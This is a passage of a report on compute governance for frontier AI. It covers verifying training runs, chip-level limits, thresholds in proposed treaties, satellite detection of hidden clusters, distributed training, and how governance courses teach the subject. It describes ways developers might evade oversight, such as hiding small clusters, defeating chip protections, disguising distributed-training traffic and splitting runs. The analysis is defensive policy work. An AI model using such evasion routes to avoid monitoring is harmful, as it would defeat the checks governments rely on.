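Repeating 1% of a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 690,000 chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that would cost $1 million to $2.1 million, which a government could afford. Keeping the developer's data and weights confidential is harder, because the inspectors need them to repeat the work. Shavit suggests using a neutral cluster that both sides trust, and the UN scientists suggest data centres that rival countries build and guard together. Nobody has yet proved that this kind of record is secure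 against forgery.

Chips can also produce evidence about a model without revealing it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to look into. A developer and an evaluator could agree on a testing program, then the developer would put the model in this environment and the evaluator would add a secret set of test questions. Both would learn only the score.

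Nvidia's H100 has such an environment, but Ansari reports that existing versions did not cover jobs spread across several GPUs. Frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia has said a later generation will support such jobs. The UN scientists also doubt that today's versions are secure against every government.

### Limits built into the hardware

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature of a chip or server that reports on or limits how someone uses it. Location checks and signed logs are examples. More ambitious designs would stop a chip from running work that exceeds a legal limit.

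In a design by the researcher James Petrie, each chip has a usage allowance that falls as it computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops working until a regulator sends a new licence. About 10,000 small security circuits on each chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, would enforce this. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100.

Another design puts one supervising processor in a sealed case between the AI chip and the outside world. Engineers could protect one case more easily than thousands of exposed circuits. But all the chip's data would pass through that processor, and nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

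The H100 already counts its operations, so adapting its counters would be the cheapest option. But engineers designed the counters to find faults, and firmware can access them, so they are a weak defence against a dishonest owner.

A chip without a valid licence could be slowed down instead of switched off. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which such a chip runs at 1% of its normal speed. A training run that normally takes 29 days would then take almost eight years.

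No working prototype of these controls exists. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If work began in January 2027, the controls would reach enough chips between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Among the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted, the most optimistic thought that tens of millions of dollars and two years would be enough to start large-scale production, while the most pessimistic thought that hardware checks between rival governments were impossible.

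How secure the hardware must be depends on who might attack it. Ansari argues that it does not have to be unbreakable. For companies and criminals, breaking it only has to cost more than obeying the rules. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but not on thousands one by one, and inspectors might find traces of the attempt. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture would be more dangerous because it could affect every chip of that type.

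### Limits in proposed international agreements

Regulators can oversee companies in their own country mostly with existing methods, such as checking cloud billing records. A treaty between rival countries would need much stronger proof, and most of the methods that could provide it are among the least developed.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for checking or enforcing an international AI agreement. Four set numerical limits. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, followed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. The highest come from Anthony Aguirre and from Miotti and colleagues.

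| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on processing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, prohibition above 10^20 |

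These limits would have very different effects. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model with a compute figure on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025. A limit of 10^25 would have prohibited all 33 models on the list, and 10^24 is only about three times the compute used for GPT-3. Under Miotti and colleagues' proposal, most developers would reach the speed limit first, because a run of 10^27 FLOP takes more than three years at 10^19 FLOP/s.

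A lower limit is safer if governments can enforce it, but it requires them to find smaller hidden clusters. The next table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions of sites of different sizes and shows how long the chips at each site would take to reach each limit at 40% of their peak speed.

| H100s in the hidden cluster | Cooling visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
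|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | Large chillers or cooling towers | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, so governments would have little chance of finding every cluster that could exceed 10^24 FLOP within a year. A developer would need about 80,000 H100s to exceed 10^27 FLOP in a year, and those would be much harder to hide.

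Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for detecting sites above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Their threshold rests on a single study, in which image-recognition software found every larger site in the sample but missed four smaller ones. The Federation of American Scientists gives a more cautious range of 50 to 100 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not completely rule out a secret cluster of even 100,000 H100s if the owner actively hides it.

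They also estimate that about a million AI chips could remain unaccounted for after governments had traced as many as possible. A million H100s in one place could do 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days.

Finding hidden chips is therefore the part of an agreement most likely to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident that governments could track new chips and supervise the data centres that countries declare. They analyse only technical feasibility, not how countries would respond to a violation.

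### Lessons from nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It keeps accounts of the material that countries declare, compares them with inspections and camera recordings, and uses satellite images and environmental samples to look for undeclared activity. An AI treaty could similarly combine a chip registry with inspections and power readings, so that anyone cheating would have to evade several independent checks.

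Nuclear history also shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Barnett says world leaders are unlikely to accept similar checks on AI today, but might if they feared that an AI race would end in catastrophe.

Some past treaties let one country demand an inspection of another, but Uppsala University (2026) notes that countries have not used this right when the suspect had a powerful ally. Its researchers propose a global network that monitors power grids, chip exports and cloud use. Unusual readings would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation.

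The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways. Nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, but chips do not. Inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is, whereas the same chip can run a medical model one day and a dangerous one the next. A country can hand over or destroy its nuclear material, but it can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. The nuclear inspection system also took decades to build, and AI is developing much faster.

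### The UN brief and the Nordic initiative

The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends starting with simpler methods, such as reports from developers and logs that are hard to falsify. The board also considers it technically feasible for cloud companies to withhold chips for a very large training run until the developer has notified its government or an international body. Heim and colleagues propose a similar measure.

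Political support for an international body has grown. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on the Finnish president's website. It asks UN members to work towards an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI systems reach certain capabilities. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

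Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and Singapore, supported the call at its launch. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* notes that the call is not binding and doesn't say which capabilities would lead to action. The United States and China had not signed. Most AI compute is in those two countries, so an inspection system without them would miss most of it.

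### Distributed training and the closing window

Every method described so far rests on the assumption that training a dangerous model takes a large cluster. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that this may stop being true before governments decide to act. One reason is that better algorithms can reduce the computing power needed for training. Another is distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together.

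Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their results, whereas in ordinary training they exchange data almost constantly. One such project, INTELLECT-1, combined results only once every 38 minutes. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 16 bits each, a site has to send about 20 gigabytes each time, which takes under three minutes on a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

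Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents. The largest is about a fortieth the size of Llama 3.1-405B, and researchers do not know whether the method can keep up with frontier models. If it can, a developer could spread a prohibited run over many sites that are each too small to attract attention, and limits on the links between chips would be much less useful. Milton Mueller, a critic whom Ansari cites, regards AI compute as ordinary distributed computing, which governments could regulate only by controlling computing in general.

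Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, because the model has to fit into that memory. They could also monitor smaller clusters, but this would be more intrusive and cost more. Internet providers could look for traffic typical of distributed training, though a skilled developer might disguise it. Intelligence agencies could search for secret projects.

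Some changes would be nearly impossible to undo. Governments cannot make researchers forget a better algorithm, and they cannot prove that all copies of a dangerous model are gone. People might not notice when it became too late, so Barnett wants governments to prepare now, even if they never restrict AI. He recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries that are unlikely to accept inspections, and paying for research on monitoring. Small buyers would mostly rent chips from large data centres instead of owning them. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main AI data centres are.

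The case for acting early is strong for measures that are cheap and would be useful even if no country ever signed a treaty. A chip registry, for example, would help enforce today's export controls. The case is weaker for measures like discouraging small companies from owning chips, which would make those companies more dependent on a few cloud providers for the sake of restrictions that governments may never adopt.

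### Privacy, security, cost and sovereignty

Inspectors who know more about what a chip is computing can enforce rules better, but they also learn more about its owner. Trusted execution environments would reduce this problem, but Ansari sees an unavoidable conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification.

Governments have similar concerns about national security. The location or size of a military data centre could be useful to an enemy, so a country might exclude such sites from inspection. Rivals would then suspect it of training prohibited models there. Barnett suggests using satellite images, power infrastructure and supply records for sites that inspectors can't enter. Countries would also want to examine any monitoring hardware themselves, in case another government had built in a secret way to access it.

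Location software costs little, but companies may lose time proving they comply. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under the new US export rules. He was still willing to install Nvidia's tool if it helped them get approval. For controls built into chips, Ansari leaves out the extra chip area, electricity and manufacturing expense, so the total cost is unknown.

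Sovereignty may be the hardest objection to answer. The IAEA works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off a reactor, but whoever issues licences for AI chips could disable another country's data centres. The United States would have most of this power at first because its companies design most of the chips. Some researchers propose that a majority of a group of governments should have to approve a licence, but nobody has worked out in detail how those governments would share control.

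A check that only reports a chip's location is easier to accept than one that can disable the chip. However, Barnett wants new chips to work only if they can securely confirm where they are, so that owners can't turn the check off. This would make the check much more effective, but it would also let whoever controls the landmark servers shut down chips abroad.

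## How AI governance courses teach compute

Courses on AI governance cover chip supply, compute thresholds and export controls, usually in one or two class meetings. Published syllabuses list topics and readings but don't show what happens in class, and hardly anyone has studied what students learn.

### What the courses cover

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), taught at Stanford in autumn 2025, included four lectures that discussed compute. Its teachers come from law, political science and computer science, and students need no technical background.

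| Lecture | What students study about compute | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 8. US law and policy | Thresholds in Californian bills, President Biden's 2023 order | Hooker's critique of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler's defence of them, three others |
| 10. The AI economy | How access to compute can strengthen the largest companies | Two on competition law, seven on jobs |
| 11. Hardware, infrastructure and energy | Data centres, their energy use, ways to oversee compute | Five on energy and the environment, one on hardware-enabled mechanisms, one on companies' goals |
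| 12. National security | Chip supply, export controls, international oversight of training | A guide to the AI Diffusion Rule, four on geopolitics and international governance |

Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper and a policy memo, and design a test of a model capability. So they could finish the course without estimating how much compute a model took to train.

MIT AI Alignment, a student group, spends much less time on compute. Its *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no homework, and one weekly meeting covers liability law, compute governance, export controls and other regulatory tools. According to MIT's *Week 7*, participants should afterwards be able to describe how governments can use compute for visibility, allocation and enforcement, explain the strengths and limitations of doing so, and assess how well American export controls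 have worked.

Harvard Kennedy School's introductory course *DPI-685* covers the infrastructure behind AI systems and "the geopolitics of compute". The AI Safety Book, a textbook from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has a section called *Compute Governance*. The section's review questions cover what makes compute important, why it is easier to govern than data and algorithms, and how being able to count it helps.

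In Africa, the ILINA programme ran a seminar on AI safety governance in mid-2025. Abungu's syllabus, *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus*, starts with what a computer is and reaches "Governing compute and training data" in week 7. Participants discuss limits on access to high-end GPUs, monitoring and reporting, and the downsides of such policies. They also read the parts of the EU AI Act on training data and the duties of general-purpose model developers.

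Sankaran's *Supercomputers, Bombs, and Geopolitics*, a course at the University of Texas, is entirely about computing power. It begins with how faster computers help people develop weapons. Students then examine earlier attempts to deny technology to rivals, such as CoCom, through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, and use these cases to judge today's controls on chips. The course is closer to the study of arms control than to AI safety, and it gives students evidence from policies whose results are already known.

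### From the AI triad to a course unit

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then at Georgetown University, wrote a paper for national security strategists that called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Lennart Heim quotes the definition in *Transformative AI and Compute*, a reading list that also includes Tim Hwang's 2018 paper on computing power and the social impact of AI. Buchanan was therefore not the first to connect computing power with AI's impact, but the triad gave teachers a simple way to introduce the connection.

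BlueDot Impact, a British nonprofit that runs online courses, used the paper in its 2023 course on AI governance. A participant's copy of the reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), lists Buchanan first in week 1. Week 5, on non-proliferation (stopping a dangerous technology from spreading), began with a primer on AI chips and an introductory talk by Heim. In week 6, on international agreements, participants read Yonadav Shavit's proposal for checking what developers train.

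Compute was only part of that fifth week. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* estimates that the main resources take under two hours in total, and three of the five are about other subjects, such as competition for skilled workers. Participants who wanted more could read about the semiconductor supply chain or use Heim's reading list.

BlueDot Impact based the overall structure of its *Primer on AI Chips* on a draft of the paper on computing power that Sastry, Heim and colleagues published the following year. BlueDot's participants therefore learned the main argument for compute governance before the paper came out.

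The material then spread quickly because BlueDot let others reuse it. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, BlueDot's 2024 course page, says that experts at the University of Cambridge and GovAI helped design the curriculum, and that student societies and workplaces could run their own versions. In *AI Governance*, Nie (2024) adapted the 2023 curriculum for a course at Sciences Po in France and published the slides for other teachers. Harvard's AI safety club also made a modified version, which a participant describes in *Governance Course*.

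Some students' work also became teaching material. Sophia Jarvis wrote *Compute governance literature review* as a final project for BlueDot's AI alignment course, and Abungu later assigned it as required reading at ILINA.

Heim's work appears in all four of the detailed reading lists. BlueDot used the introductory talk, the MIT group assigns the summary of the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, and Abungu suggests the full paper. The Stanford teachers assign three works Heim wrote or co-wrote, on thresholds, hardware-enabled mechanisms and the Diffusion Rule. Heim has written a large share of the research in this field, so it is unsurprising that students in quite different courses learn the subject largely from one researcher and a small group of co-authors.

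### Why teachers include it

BlueDot gives the most detailed reasons for teaching compute. Its primer argues that governments able to regulate the large-scale use of AI chips could probably decide who develops frontier AI and under what rules, and that they could do this without regulating most other computer chips. The MIT group calls compute governance "a uniquely promising policy lever" because so few companies control the chip supply chain.

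Sankaran includes compute for a different reason. American policymakers are already restricting access to it, so students need to understand the science and politics behind the restrictions. This reason is stronger because it doesn't depend on the policy being a good one. A student who thinks export controls are a mistake still has to know what they cover. A teacher who includes compute because restricting it is a promising policy may be inclined to teach that policy favourably.

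The Harvard course has the broader aim of teaching students to connect the technical features of AI systems to the legal tools for overseeing them. Compute suits this aim well because laws such as the EU AI Act use this technical measure to decide who has legal duties. The course description does not single out compute for this purpose, so the connection is an inference.

Compute probably also appeals to teachers because it is concrete. Without writing any code, students can estimate a model's training compute with one multiplication, compare the result with a legal threshold, and look at satellite images of the data centre. None of these teachers gives this reason, but it would help explain why law and policy schools teach such a technical subject.

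### How common is it?

The evidence does not show that AI governance courses in general are teaching more about compute. Two of the four Stanford teachers, Anka Reuel and Sanmi Koyejo, had taught an earlier course, which began in January 2025. Its Stanford programme had no lecture on compute, but it included scaling laws in a session on data and a case study of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By the autumn, Reuel and Koyejo were helping to teach a course with a whole lecture on hardware and energy.

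BlueDot Impact presented compute as a main topic in 2023 but seems to have since stopped doing so. In the spring 2026 outline of its 40-hour course *Frontier AI Governance*, none of the six unit titles mentions compute. The units cover the current state of frontier AI, power and dependencies, competing proposals, race conditions, contested questions and participants' next steps. Compute could easily come up under dependencies or proposals, and several pages in the outline were still unfinished.

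Two examples that point in opposite directions can't establish a trend. In neighbouring fields, *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025) surveyed syllabuses from American courses on AI and related subjects, and *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) surveyed those from courses on programming with AI. There seems to be no such survey for AI governance. Researchers could do one by collecting the syllabuses of the same courses every year and recording how many hours and readings each gives to compute.

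Anyone surveying how AI governance courses teach compute would first have to decide what counts as teaching it. Brown University's autumn 2026 seminar *So you think you want to govern AI?* lists "technical infrastructure" as one form that governance can take, which could equally mean chips, software or technical standards. A survey that relied on public syllabuses would also miss courses whose teachers don't publish them.

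Many courses with "AI governance" in their titles focus on subjects other than compute. Santa Clara Law's *NEW Course* (2025) announces a spring 2026 class on issues like risk, bias, ethics and privacy. The University of Waterloo in Canada sells a four-week executive course, WatSPEED's *AI Governance and Risk*, that emphasises trust, accountability, privacy and compliance. BIICL, a British legal institute, ran its *Short Course* (2024) with Singapore Management University and started it with law, ethics and theory. Open Forum AI's *Public-Sector AI Curriculum* lists skills such as policy writing and understanding bias.

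Even courses close to AI safety don't always list compute among their topics. In 2025, two European groups, ENAIS and AIS Hungary, announced an intermediate policy course covering national security, information warfare and lessons from the history of other technologies. The announcement does not mention compute, although the national security sessions could well include export controls.

*AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025), by Weuts, Bleher and colleagues at universities in Europe, China and the Philippines, proposes a 17-week course with no module on compute, chips or energy. Its eight modules cover machine learning, operational failures such as bias, European and Chinese law, and ethics. Students learn that the EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, but not how to estimate the training compute on which those rules depend.

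The difference probably reflects what students will do after the course. A compliance officer choosing software for a bank needs to know far more about privacy and discrimination than about chip packaging. Someone advising a government on frontier AI needs to know about both chips and law. Since 2023, compute has become a regular topic in courses for future government advisers, but there is little sign of it in courses for compliance officers.

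### Critics, energy and unequal access

Two of the four detailed reading lists include an outside critic in the main readings on compute. The Stanford teachers assign a paper by Hooker and one by Heim and Koessler for the same lecture. The two papers are similar in length and reach different conclusions about whether training compute is a useful first filter for risk, so students can compare the arguments. At ILINA, Abungu requires an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner that argues against non-proliferation as a response to AI misuse. An optional reading proposes regulating companies instead of models.

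None of the MIT group's five core readings is titled as a case against compute governance. However, Heim and colleagues warn in their summary that governing compute could create new risks for society, and another reading examines what export controls have and haven't achieved. Participants therefore read some criticism, although much of it comes from supporters of the policy.

BlueDot's primer discusses three ways compute governance might fail. Developers may need less compute as algorithms improve, rich countries could use large numbers of older chips, and a new kind of hardware could make today's supply chain less important. The primer says little about the harm compute governance could do if it worked, such as giving officials too much power or exposing companies' private information. The review questions in the AI Safety Book are more one-sided, because all three ask students to explain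 why compute matters or is governable. A teacher could fix this by adding a fourth question about when a compute threshold would miss a dangerous model.

Courses differ widely in how much attention they give energy. At Stanford, most of the reading for the hardware lecture is about energy, including work on carbon emissions and an estimate of how much electricity ChatGPT uses. None of the 33 titles on the MIT group's list for the week is about energy or the environment. This is understandable in a course on preventing loss of control over AI, but participants could learn how chips move across borders without learning why a town might refuse a data centre.

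All four courses cover unequal access less than export controls. Abungu suggests a newspaper investigation of the global divide in AI computing power. The Stanford course deals with access partly through competition law and has a reading on how the rest of the world can take part in AI development and governance. The BlueDot primer mentions that governments could subsidise compute for beneficial projects, but spends far more space on restricting it. None of the four lists has a main reading on a public programme such as NAIRR or the European AI Factories. This gap is surprising because many students will work in countries whose governments have more influence over public compute than over the chip supply chain.

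### How quickly readings go out of date

The Stanford teachers required students to read a 21-page guide to the AI Diffusion Rule for a class on 29 October 2025. The US government had dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with it. The syllabus lists the one-page announcement of that decision only as supplementary reading, so a student who read just the required material could have thought the rule was still in force.

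The guide still had some use as a case study in grouping countries. It became more relevant again in November 2026, when the United States singled out five more countries for licence requirements. Abungu dealt with the same problem by suggesting two law-firm notes, one on the Biden administration's restrictions and one on the Trump administration's change of direction.

BlueDot's primer shows how technical facts become outdated. In August 2023 it reported that earlier analyses had not found chip packaging to be a bottleneck, although it mentioned some recent shortages. By 2026 TSMC's customers were short of packaging capacity. High-bandwidth memory was also scarce in 2026, but the primer's overview of the supply chain has no separate entry for it. The primer says developers train frontier models only on chips designed by Nvidia and Google, but Anthropic now also uses Amazon's.

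Most of the primer's basic explanation of chips and training still holds, so teachers can keep an old introduction to these ideas and replace the readings on laws, prices and market shares every term. They should also put a date next to every legal threshold on their slides.

The law professors and others who wrote a shared syllabus on Open Casebook think no scholar can follow all the new regulations and resources alone, and they proposed a mailing list for exchanging readings and exercises. BlueDot Impact's central curriculum served a similar purpose, and its *Governance Course* records an update in April 2025. But when many groups copy one curriculum, they also copy its mistakes, and their versions may not change when the original does.

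### What students learn

No study appears to have measured what students learn about compute. Weuts and colleagues note that little robust evidence shows which ways of teaching AI ethics work, and they call on universities to assess learning outcomes and publish the results.

The closest evidence comes from a course on AI safety described in *Beyond Prompting* (Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen, 2026). The course had weekly lectures, guest talks, group discussions and a final project on evaluating and reducing risks. In a survey at the end, students reported learning a great deal, and one project later became a peer-reviewed workshop paper. These results suggest that students liked the course and that at least one did good work, but students can feel well informed about a subject and still get the calculations wrong.

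BlueDot's testimonials are also weak evidence of its course's effect. Several graduates say the course helped them change careers, and some now work for the British government. But BlueDot chose whom to quote, and people who apply for a course on AI governance may already be planning to enter the field. To find out what the teaching adds, a university would have to test students before and after the course, preferably with a comparison group that studied something else.

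### A class exercise on one training run

A two-hour class could cover much of the subject by examining how the rules apply to one training run. Suppose a developer in Singapore with a Chinese parent company wants to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The developer plans to rent 20,000 H100s that are already in a Malaysian data centre, and to sell the model in Europe and California. The developer's annual revenue is $50 million.

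Students start with the 6ND rule, which gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They then work out how long the run takes if the chips average 40% of their peak speed:

20,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s

(3.6 × 10^25) ÷ (7.9 × 10^18) ≈ 4.6 million seconds, or 53 days

At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run costs about $38 million to $76 million. Students then compare these figures with the rules in force in early December 2026.

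| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US limit on remote access by Chinese companies | 20,000 × 15,824 ≈ 316 million TPP, against a limit of 12 million | The data centre needs a licence |
| EU AI Act | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against 10^25 | The developer must notify the Commission and manage the model's risks |
| California's SB 53 | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, against 10^26 | No frontier-model duties |
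| Malaysia's planned disclosure law | None | No duty yet, because the government expects to introduce the bill in 2027 |

The table shows that American and European officials would measure different things. The American limit applies to the power of the chips a developer can use, even if it uses them for only a day, while the European threshold applies to the total number of operations, however long they take.

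Students then change one fact at a time. If the developer rents the same chips in Virginia, the American limit probably no longer applies, but its European duties stay the same. If it trains on 42 trillion tokens, it passes 10^26 FLOP and comes under California's law, though only the lighter duties apply because its revenue is low. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic could cut the training time to about 26 days without changing the result under any of these rules.

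A student will probably suggest staying below the American limit by renting only 758 H100s, but the run would then take almost four years. Another may suggest splitting the 20,000 chips among 27 unconnected data centres, which leads to a discussion of distributed training and how long the limit will remain useful.

The class can then ask who could check the developer's figures. The data centre has billing records, but a satellite might not help much. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so with overheads this part of the data centre needs about 28 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say a satellite could detect that much, but the Federation of American Scientists says it could not.

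Weuts and colleagues suggest mock regulatory hearings, which would suit the last half hour. One group represents the developer, and others represent the data centre, the US Bureau of Industry and Security and the European Commission. Another group argues that the rules target the wrong thing. It could cite a small distilled model that falls below both thresholds, and the regulators would have to explain how they would find it.

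Teachers could also use the exercise to measure learning by giving students a similar case before the class and another a month later, with different chips, countries and amounts of data. Marking the calculations separately from the legal conclusions would show whether students had trouble with the arithmetic or the law.
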